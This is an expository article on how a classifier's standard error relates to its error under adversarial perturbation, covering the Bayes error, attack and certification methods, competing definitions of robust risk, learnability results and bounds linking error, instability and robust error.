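# How a classifier's error under adversarial perturbation relates to its standard error

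## Classifiers, true labels and small perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. Its standard error is the fraction of ordinary inputs that it gets wrong. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by an attacker to make the classifier's answer wrong, and the robust error is the fraction of inputs on which such an attacker can succeed. The two rates can differ greatly. Some networks that misread fewer than 2% of handwritten digits have misread all of them after changes that a person can hardly see. Since 2013, many machine learning researchers have tried to work out how the two rates relate.

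### Standard error and the best possible classifier

Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label, meaning its correct class. An error rate also depends on which inputs turn up and how often. A data distribution supplies this: it fixes how likely every pair $(x, y)$ is. The standard error of $h$ is then

$$E(h) = P[h(x) \neq y],$$

the probability of a wrong answer on a freshly drawn, unchanged input. Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is $1 - E$. Nobody knows the distribution behind real photographs, so researchers estimate $E$ by counting mistakes on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training. (The labels in a test set are recorded labels, and some of them may be wrong. The definition refers to the true ones.)

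Suppose for now that there are two classes, 0 and 1. The label probability

$$\eta(x) = P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

is the probability that an input which looks like $x$ belongs to class 1. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even though every input has a correct class, because $x$ is only the information that reaches the classifier. A coarse thumbnail of an animal might have come from a photograph of a cat or from one of a dog. There is a fact about which animal it was, but the pixels do not settle it.

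The best possible strategy follows directly. At a given $x$, the answer 1 is wrong with probability $1 - \eta(x)$ and the answer 0 is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, so the best choice is 1 when $\eta(x)$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise. This rule is the Bayes classifier. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, name the classes $-1$ and $+1$ and write the same rule as $\mathrm{sign}(2\eta(x) - 1)$. Its standard error, the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller of the two probabilities:

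$$E^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1 - \eta(x)\}\right].$$

Take a distribution in which 80% of inputs are unambiguous and the other 20% have $\eta(x) = 0.7$. The Bayes classifier answers 1 on the ambiguous inputs and is wrong on 30% of them, so $E^* = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$. More data or a bigger network cannot push the error below that. (With more than two classes the rule is to pick the most probable class, and the error at $x$ is one minus that class's probability.)

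The Bayes error is zero only when the classes do not overlap. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues note in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) that it tends to be low for natural images and higher for medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label. For the low end, they cite a test error of 0.21% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

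The Bayes error of a real dataset is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark in this subject, holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and cat. Its makers searched the internet for each class name, shrank the images they found, and then had people remove the mislabelled ones. A later version of the test set, CIFAR-10H, has around 50 human votes per image, from people who saw only the shrunken picture. If one treats the share of votes as $\eta(x)$ and applies the formula, the resulting Bayes error is higher than the measured error of a Vision Transformer. No classifier can beat the Bayes error of its own distribution, so something is wrong. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, argue that the votes record how unsure people are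 about a tiny picture, whereas the original labels resemble labels assigned at full size. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the Vision Transformer's error was 0.05%, which suggests that the true Bayes error there is at most about that.

### Norms and the perturbation radius

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a way to measure its size. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ numbers. Each number is between 0 and 255 in the file, and researchers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of 3072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the image.

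A norm measures the size of $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use, and the set of all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$.

The most common setting is CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses this radius along with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Each allows perturbations that the other forbids. Changing all 3072 values by the full 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ limit, while changing a single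 value by half its range satisfies the $\ell_2$ limit but not the $\ell_\infty$ one. A robust error therefore means little without its norm and radius.

Researchers score the answer on the perturbed image against the true label of the *original* image, which is fair only if the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Croce and colleagues use radii from earlier work that are meant to ensure this. At larger radii, the condition can fail completely. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. A norm also doesn't capture what people see as similar, since shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can produce a large $\delta$. Robustness inside a small ball is therefore best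 read as a minimum requirement.

### The discovery that accurate classifiers are fragile

The modern subject began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser that kept pixel values in their legal range and balanced the size of the change against the network's loss, a training score that is low when the network puts high probability on the chosen class. They tried it on MNIST networks, on AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, and on a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. The search succeeded for every sample in every network. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures printed in the paper as "ostrich", with an average change of about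 0.0065 per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale.

On MNIST, vulnerability to small deliberate changes had little to do with ordinary accuracy. One network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.54%, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to 0%. Random noise at a strength of 0.1, larger than the deliberate changes, caused no errors on those images. At 0.3, it caused errors on 4.3% of them.

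Networks share part of this weakness even when they have no training images in common, so it does not come only from a particular training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each, and tested the second network on the images that fooled the first. At minimal strength, the changes made the second network misclassify only 5.9% of the images. When the changes were scaled up to a size of 0.1, it misclassified 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that plain linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause either.

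Szegedy and colleagues offered a guess about how a network can be right almost always and yet have a mistake next to every input. The misclassified inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but spread so finely that one lies close to nearly every test image. The rational numbers are similar in that they take up no length on the number line but come arbitrarily near every point. The researchers said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

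### Attacks and certificates

Robust error is the probability that at least one perturbation within the radius makes the classifier's answer differ from the original input's true label. Confirming that no such perturbation exists means ruling out every point in a 3072-dimensional ball. This problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers look for lower and upper bounds on robust error.

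An attack searches for a perturbation that works. The simplest uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value changes. For a small change the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all input values, of the change times the gradient. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the attacker gets the most out of this sum by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

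$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

This also suggests why random noise has so little effect. Suppose all 3072 gradients have the same magnitude $g$. The attacker's changes all raise the loss, by a total of $3072\,\varepsilon g$. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical net effect is about $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon g \approx 55\,\varepsilon g$, which is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

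Real networks are not linear, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds more failures by taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each, and moving the point back into the allowed ball whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with the single-step method and got an error of 43.9%. The error rose to 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 54.2% with twenty. The network and its robust error were the same throughout, so the measured error rose only because the search improved.

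An attack that finds a misclassified perturbation of an input shows that the classifier is not robust at that point. If the attack finds none, the classifier may be robust there or the search may have missed one (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). An attack therefore gives a lower estimate of robust error, or equivalently an upper estimate of robust accuracy (one minus robust error), and a weak attack can make the classifier look more robust than it is.

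Weak attacks can greatly overstate a model's robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a third looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. They ran it on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. For another model, one of the four attacks found no failures beyond the model's ordinary mistakes, so that attack alone would have put robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as standard accuracy. The random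 search brought it down to 20.44%.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the classifier's answer at a given input. One simple kind uses the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest score. If this margin provably shrinks by at most $L$ per unit of perturbation, and it exceeds $L\varepsilon$, then no allowed perturbation can change the answer. For a deep network, $L$ is usually a large overestimate, so sharper methods track the range of values that each layer could produce. These methods are still conservative and fail to certify many inputs that are in fact safe. Counting every uncertified input as a failure gives an upper estimate of robust error.

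Occasionally a model has both estimates, and they are close. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so its robust error on the test set is between 6.04% and 6.68%. On CIFAR-10, certificates are usually much looser, and Croce and colleagues report only attack results, so the robust errors on their leaderboard are all lower estimates.

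### From one error rate to another

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current network, typically with PGD, and then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the perturbed inputs. This greatly reduces robust error but usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at radius 8/255. The most robust of them correctly classifies 93.6% of unchanged images, 5.9 points below the best undefended model, and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

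That model has a standard error of 6.4% and a robust error of at least 24.72%. The early MNIST network had a lower standard error, 1.54%, but no resistance to attack. Researchers also disagree on what to count as an error once an input has changed, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) lists three definitions in common use. The underlying question is what we can infer about the others from one error rate.

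## Three ways to count an error under perturbation

Suppose an attacker changes an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$, and the classifier answers $h(x')$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, observed that researchers had been deciding whether the attack worked by comparing $h(x')$ with one of three things: the classifier's own answer at $x$, the true label of $x$, or the true label of $x'$. The choice can determine whether a flawless classifier has a risk of 0% or 20%, and whether a simple rule is learnable.

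### The three comparisons

We write $c(x)$ for the true label of $x$ and assume for now that every input has exactly one, including inputs that never appear in the data. We write $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$.

Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if the answer at $x'$ differs from the answer at $x$:

$$S(h) = P[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : h(x') \neq h(x)].$$

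This is the instability of $h$. The formula does not use true labels, so a classifier can have zero instability and still be useless. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction.

The corrupted-instance definition is the familiar robust error, which compares the answer at $x'$ with the true label of $x$:

$$R(h) = P[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : h(x') \neq c(x)].$$

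This definition uses $c(x)$ as the label for every point $x'$ in the ball, even if the true label of $x'$ is different.

Under the error-region definition, the attack succeeds if the answer at $x'$ is wrong for $x'$ itself:

$$R_{\mathrm{ER}}(h) = P[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : h(x') \neq c(x')].$$

The attacker succeeds by perturbing $x$ into the error region, the set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong. Success depends only on the classifier's prediction and the true label at the perturbed input, not on their values at $x$. An attack can therefore succeed without changing the prediction if the perturbation changes the true label.

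An attacker may leave the input unchanged, so every ordinary mistake counts towards both $R$ and $R_{\mathrm{ER}}$, but not necessarily towards $S$.

The three counts differ in a one-dimensional example. Let $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, let the true label be 1 when $x$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Classifier | Standard error | Prediction change ($S$) | Corrupted instance ($R$) | Error region ($R_{\mathrm{ER}}$) |
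|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 above 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| True rule (answer 1 above 0.5) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always answer 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The classifier with its threshold at 0.45 is wrong on the strip from 0.45 to 0.5. Its answer changes at 0.45, so the attacker can flip it for any input between 0.35 and 0.55, which gives $S = 0.20$. The robust error happens to cover the same inputs, but it includes the strip for a different reason, which is that the classifier is wrong there before the attacker does anything. A flip on the strip corrects the answer, even though $S$ counts it as a failure. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of which input is the adversarial example when one is misclassified and its neighbour is not. The error-region risk covers everything within 0.1 of the strip, from 0.35 to 0.60. Its extra 0.05 comes from inputs between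 0.55 and 0.60, which the attacker can move to just below 0.5, where the true label is 0 but the classifier still answers 1.

The true rule makes no mistakes, but its answer correctly changes at 0.5, so both $S$ and $R$ count every input within 0.1 of that point as an error. The constant classifier is perfectly stable but wrong half the time.

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together make all three definitions agree. Initial correctness, which means $h(x) = c(x)$ for every input that can occur, makes the formulas for $S$ and $R$ identical. Truth proximity, which means $c(x') = c(x)$ for every $x'$ in the ball, makes $R$ and $R_{\mathrm{ER}}$ identical.

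In the example, truth proximity fails for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose these inputs never occur and $x$ is uniform over the rest. The threshold at 0.45 now makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, and its three risks all equal 0.0625 because of the inputs between 0.35 and 0.40. All three risks are zero for the true rule. The constant classifier still has $S = 0$, and its $R = R_{\mathrm{ER}} = 0.5$ because it is wrong on half of the inputs before any perturbation.

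Papers still use different definitions. Of two papers from November 2025, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) counts a perturbed input as adversarial if its predicted label differs from the one predicted for $x$, while *PRBench* (2025) counts it as adversarial if its predicted label differs from the ground-truth label. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions can produce claims that only seem to contradict each other.

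### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on the problem of learning monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest in learning theory. An input is a string of $n$ bits, all strings are equally likely, and a perturbation flips some of the bits. A monotone conjunction picks out certain positions and outputs 1 exactly when all the bits there are 1. The true rule $c$ and the learned rule $h$ are both monotone conjunctions, and they use $|c|$ and $|h|$ positions respectively.

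Instead of fixing a radius, one can ask how many bits the attacker must flip on average. Under prediction change, the result is exact:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|h| + 2^{-|h|}.$$

A random string has zeros in about half of the positions that $h$ uses, and the attacker must turn all of them into ones to change the output from 0 to 1. The small second term accounts for the rare strings on which $h$ already outputs 1, where a single flip is enough. The corrupted-instance figure lies between $|h|/4$ and $|h| + 1/2$, so it also grows with the size of the learned rule. The error-region figure grows with the smaller of $|h|$ and $|c|$, unless $h = c$. In that case no number of flips produces a mistake, so the figure is infinite.

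They then ran FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, on strings of 100 bits. It starts with the conjunction of all 100 positions and drops a position whenever a training example with label 1 has a zero there. Each run used 7,232 training examples, and they averaged the results over 500 runs for each size of the true rule.

When the true rule used 20 or more positions, the algorithm almost always returned the conjunction it had started with. A random string satisfies a 20-position rule about once in a million, so the training set contained no examples with label 1, and the algorithm needs such examples to drop positions from the conjunction. The resulting classifier answers 0 on practically everything, and its standard error for a 20-position rule is about one in a million. Under the error-region definition, about 10 flips are enough for an attacker, because they typically change the true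 label to 1 while the classifier still answers 0. Prediction change and corrupted instance ignore the change in the true label, so under those definitions the attacker needs about 50 flips on average and the classifier looks five times as robust.

For true rules of up to eight positions, the discrepancy was reversed. FIND-S recovered the rule exactly, so the error-region figure was infinite, while prediction change gives about four flips for a rule of eight positions. Those flips change the true label along with the prediction, so the classifier is still correct.

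The gap depends on the learner as well as the problem. A second algorithm, which at these settings uses conjunctions of at most eight positions, had nearly equal values on all three measures when the true rule had 20 or more positions.

### Counting only changes that keep the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a fourth definition, which excludes the awkward perturbations altogether. It uses a reference classifier $g$, which for photographs would be human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if it meets all of these conditions:

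- the classifier agrees with the reference at $x$,
- the reference gives the same answer at $x'$ as at $x$,
- the classifier disagrees with the reference at $x'$.

Ordinary mistakes therefore count only towards the standard error, and a classifier is not penalised for following a real change of class. In the one-dimensional example, with the true rule as the reference, the threshold at 0.45 has an adversarial risk of 0.10, because the attacker can push correctly classified inputs between 0.35 and 0.45 into the strip. The true rule and the constant classifier both have zero adversarial risk, so this risk is informative only alongside the standard error.

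Suggala and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner that minimises the standard error plus $\lambda$ times this adversarial risk, for any $\lambda \geq 0$. If the reference is the Bayes classifier, every minimiser has the lowest possible standard error. The Bayes classifier has the lowest standard error by definition, and it has no adversarial risk when measured against itself, so it minimises both terms at once. Any other classifier that matches its total must also match its standard error. On this definition, accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict. Without the constraint on the reference's answer, Suggala and colleagues could prove the same result only under the margin condition that, with probability one, the reference's answer is constant throughout the ball around an input. This is truth proximity again, with the Bayes classifier taken as the truth.

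The theorem does not make adversarial training unnecessary, because two Bayes-optimal classifiers can disagree on inputs that the distribution never produces, and an attacker can use those inputs. The result also depends on the reference being Bayes-optimal. If it isn't, the two terms favor different classifiers, and the choice between them depends on $\lambda$.

### What a learner can achieve

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, the learning theorists Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", because it requires one answer throughout the ball, and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", because it requires the classifier to match the true rule exactly there. They prefer the exact version, partly because of parity rules, which label a bit string by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even.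 Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so if the adversary can flip one bit, even the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1.

But exactness makes learning much harder. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every string in the data are equal. The true rule could be "the label is the first bit" or "the label is the second bit". These rules agree on every example the learner will see, so it cannot tell which is true, however much data it has. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces a string on which the rules disagree, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. If the true rule is chosen by a coin toss, the learner's expected error-region risk is at least one half, even though its standard error can be zero.

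They extend this to a general theorem. Call a class of rules trivial if it contains at most two rules and they differ on every input. No other class is efficiently learnable in the exact sense for all distributions, even against an attacker who flips a single bit. ("Efficiently" means that the number of examples grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$.)

Assumptions about the distribution help, up to a point. Under the uniform distribution, monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable against attackers who flip on the order of $\log n$ bits, but not against attackers whose budget grows faster than that. The reason is similar to why FIND-S fails. If two conjunctions have 40 positions each and share none, a random string satisfies a given one with probability of about one in a trillion, so any realistic training set is labelled entirely with zeros, whichever of the two is the true rule.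 But with 20 flips, an attacker can satisfy one and not the other on at least nearly half of all strings. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau's 2023 thesis) shows that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the attacker's budget.

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the results are far more favourable. They use the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension makes a class learnable. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that it also suffices for robust learning, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. However, the learner may have to be improper, meaning it returns a classifier from outside the class. For some classes with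 a VC dimension of 1, every learner that stays inside the class fails.

Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed that cost. Suppose that some rule in the class has zero robust error. To reach robust error $\alpha$ with probability at least $1 - \beta$, a learner needs at most a constant times

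$$\frac{d + \log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}$$

examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Apart from the constant, this is the same as for ordinary learning. Their method draws random subsamples, keeping each example with probability one half, finds the rule with the lowest robust error on each subsample, and takes a majority vote.

These positive results do not contradict the negative ones. Constant-in-the-ball learning requires no labels at perturbed points, because the definition uses the original point's label, and the learner's target is only the best robust error that any rule in the class attains. That error can be very high. In the example with two equal bits, an adversary can make either candidate rule wrong on every input by flipping one bit, so both rules have a robust error of 1. If the class contains only those two, any output meets the target. Learnability in this sense is therefore useful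 only when the class contains a rule with low robust error.

### Small changes that alter the true label

The gap between $R$ and $R_{\mathrm{ER}}$ matters in practice only if real perturbations inside the usual radii sometimes change the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each test image, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then altered the test image towards that digit within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

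Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Share that changed what people saw |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 pixels changed on average, by any amount | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
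| $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Truth proximity therefore fails on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, which is standard for that dataset, and it fails for most images at 0.4. These results may understate the failures, since a better search could find more.

The researchers next checked whether classifiers' predictions matched the new human labels. On the successful images at radius 0.3, an undefended network matched the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius matched it 0% of the time. Only 21 of the 100 automated images had met the 70% threshold, so these percentages are rough, but every defended model matched the human labels less often than the undefended one at both radii. Networks trained at larger radii also matched them less often than those trained at smaller radii.

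One network had a certificate that at least 87% of its answers on the test set were correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, its answers matched the original test labels 96% of the time and the labels people gave the changed images 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically valid, but a change within the radius it covers can alter the correct answer while the network's answer stays the same.

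The same reasoning applies to the most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, which has a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% at radius 0.3. If about 21% of test images have a neighbour within that radius that people read as another digit, then at least 14% of test images both have such a neighbour and are in the certified group. The model misclassifies the neighbour of each of these images, so its error-region risk is at least about 14%, more than twice its robust error.

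Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a model can ignore such changes and still score well on the test set because the dataset has been cleaned. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so ambiguous shapes between two digits hardly occur, and crude features become predictive. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network did.

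Excessive invariance, the failure to respond to changes that matter, also occurs in undefended networks and outside small balls. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its final values. Only a few of those values, the class scores, determine the answer. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first, on both MNIST and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In another test, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position indicated the class. A standard network made no errors on the training set, but its error rose to 73.8% on test digits without the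 pixel. The researchers attribute excessive invariance to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the class but does not encourage it to use the others once it has enough.

These experiments set no limit on the size of the change, so they don't measure risk at a particular radius. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), shows the connection on an artificial task. The classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It computes a point's distance from the centre using all but 10 of the coordinates, and is still almost always right on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier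 places it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length only in the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Both failures occur because the classifier ignores those coordinates, but an evaluation that looks only for changed answers detects only the first.

Choosing a better radius cannot fully solve the problem. For a given image, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. Under any simple norm, some harmless changes are larger than $\varepsilon^*$. A classifier that is stable only below $\varepsilon^*$ may fail on those, and one that is stable beyond it will be wrong about the image whose label changed. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate this with a photograph of a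 rose hip. Noise, motion blur and altered colour saturation, each with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 240/255, leave it recognisable, while another change of the same size turns it into an image of a different class. They propose replacing the norm with a measure that rates a change as large when it points towards training images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of this kind would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier, because with one you could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

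### Which definition to use

Of the three, the error-region definition best states what people want from a classifier. It gives the true rule a risk of zero, as a measure of error should, and it counts both kinds of failure on the spheres. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. argue for it on such grounds. It is also the natural starting point for general lower bounds, which follow from how quickly an error region grows when one adds all the points near it.

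Almost nobody can measure error under this definition. Wang and colleagues and Liu both reject the definition for practical work because the true label at a perturbed input is usually unknown. Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to label a few hundred altered digits, whereas a single run of adversarial training uses millions of altered images. The definition also assumes that every point in the ball has one true label, which is doubtful for a half-erased digit and false whenever classes overlap.

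Benchmarks report robust error because it requires only a labelled test set and a way to search the ball, and it still makes sense when classes overlap. Instability can be measured even without labels. It is a poor target on its own, because a classifier that always gives the same answer minimises it, but it separates the effect of perturbation from ordinary mistakes.

The radius determines whether robust error is an acceptable substitute for error-region risk. It is not acceptable on MNIST at 0.3 or 0.4, where a robust error close to zero would be a sign of a defect. On CIFAR-10, the smallest changes that Tramèr and colleagues cite as reliably altering what people see have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255. Their evidence does not suggest that truth proximity often fails at 8/255, so the two risks should be close there.

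## How standard error, instability and robust error bound one another

Benchmarks report a defended classifier's standard and robust accuracy but rarely its instability. A simple counting argument relates all three without any assumption about the network, the data or the norm.

### Splitting the robust error

Draw an input $x$ with true label $y$, and ask whether the classifier gets it right before anyone perturbs it.

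If $h(x) \neq y$, the input counts towards the robust error without any change. Such inputs turn up with probability $E$.

If $h(x) = y$, the attacker needs a point $x'$ in the ball with $h(x') \neq y$. Because $y$ and $h(x)$ are the same class here, this is the same as $h(x') \neq h(x)$, so the attacker has to change the answer. The probability of drawing an input that is right but changeable is the boundary error:

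$$B(h) = P[h(x) = y \ \text{and}\ \exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : h(x') \neq h(x)].$$

No answer is both right and wrong, so the two probabilities add up:

$$R = E + B.$$

Zhang and colleagues stated this identity for two classes. Their classifier answers with the sign of a score, and $B$ is the probability that a correctly classified input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where the score is zero. The argument above never uses the number of classes, though. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, give the version for any number of them:

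$$R = E + (1 - E)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attacker can break.

For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, $E = 6.4\%$ and $R = 24.72\%$, so $B = 18.32\%$. Of the 10,000 test images, the model misclassifies 640 without perturbation and another 1,832 under AutoAttack, and it classifies the remaining 7,528 correctly in both cases. The attacker's success rate on correctly classified images is $a = 18.32/93.6$, or about 19.6%. The true values of $R$ and $B$ may be higher, because an attack can miss perturbations that would cause errors.

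### Adding instability

Instability counts changeable answers whether they start out right or wrong. Let $W$ be the probability that the classifier gets $x$ wrong and some perturbation changes its answer, to any other class. Then $S = B + W$, and substituting this into the identity gives

$$R = E + S - W.$$

Only inputs that the classifier gets wrong contribute to $W$, so it lies between 0 and $E$. Setting $W = 0$ gives the largest possible robust error, $E + S$, and setting $W = E$ gives $R = S$. The robust error can't be below $E$ either, because $B$ is never negative. Together:

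$$\max(E, S) \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; E + S.$$

The following example attains both the upper and lower bounds on $R$. Suppose inputs occur only at the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true label is 0 at all three, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A classifier that predicts 1 above 1.05 and 0 elsewhere is wrong at 2, and no allowed perturbation changes that prediction. It is right at 1, but an attacker can push that input over the threshold. So $E = 0.1$, $S = 0.2$ and $R = 0.3$, which is the upper bound. If the threshold is 1.95 instead, the classifier is still wrong only at 2, but this is now also the only input whose prediction can change. All three rates then equal 0.1, so $R$ is at its lower bound.

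The robust error $R$ equals the sum of the standard error $E$ and the instability $S$ when every mistake is stable. It equals $S$ when every mistake is unstable, and $E$ when every correct answer is stable, as with a classifier that always gives the same answer.

For the CIFAR-10 model, $S$ must lie between 18.32% and 24.72%. Its exact value depends only on the 640 images that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. If perturbations can change none of those answers, $S$ is 18.32%, and if they can change all of them, $S$ is 24.72%.

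### How often mistakes are unstable

Tao and colleagues measured most of this missing quantity while studying a different problem, whether a "false friend" could hide a bad model's mistakes by perturbing the test images so that the model gets them right. They found that this was easy to do. A network trained on random labels correctly classified 9.8% of unchanged images and 100% of the helpfully perturbed ones.

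A perturbation can correct a mistake only by changing the classifier's answer, so these experiments give a lower estimate of $W$. The table gives these estimates for the networks that Tao and colleagues adversarially trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

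| Dataset | $E$ | Correct answers an attack broke | Mistakes a perturbation corrected | $S$, at least | $R$ under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.6% | 39.7% | 91.7% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.9% | 38.2% | 80.7% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 52.3% | 62.9% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 52.8% | 53.4% | 46.8% | 49.9% | 78.0% |

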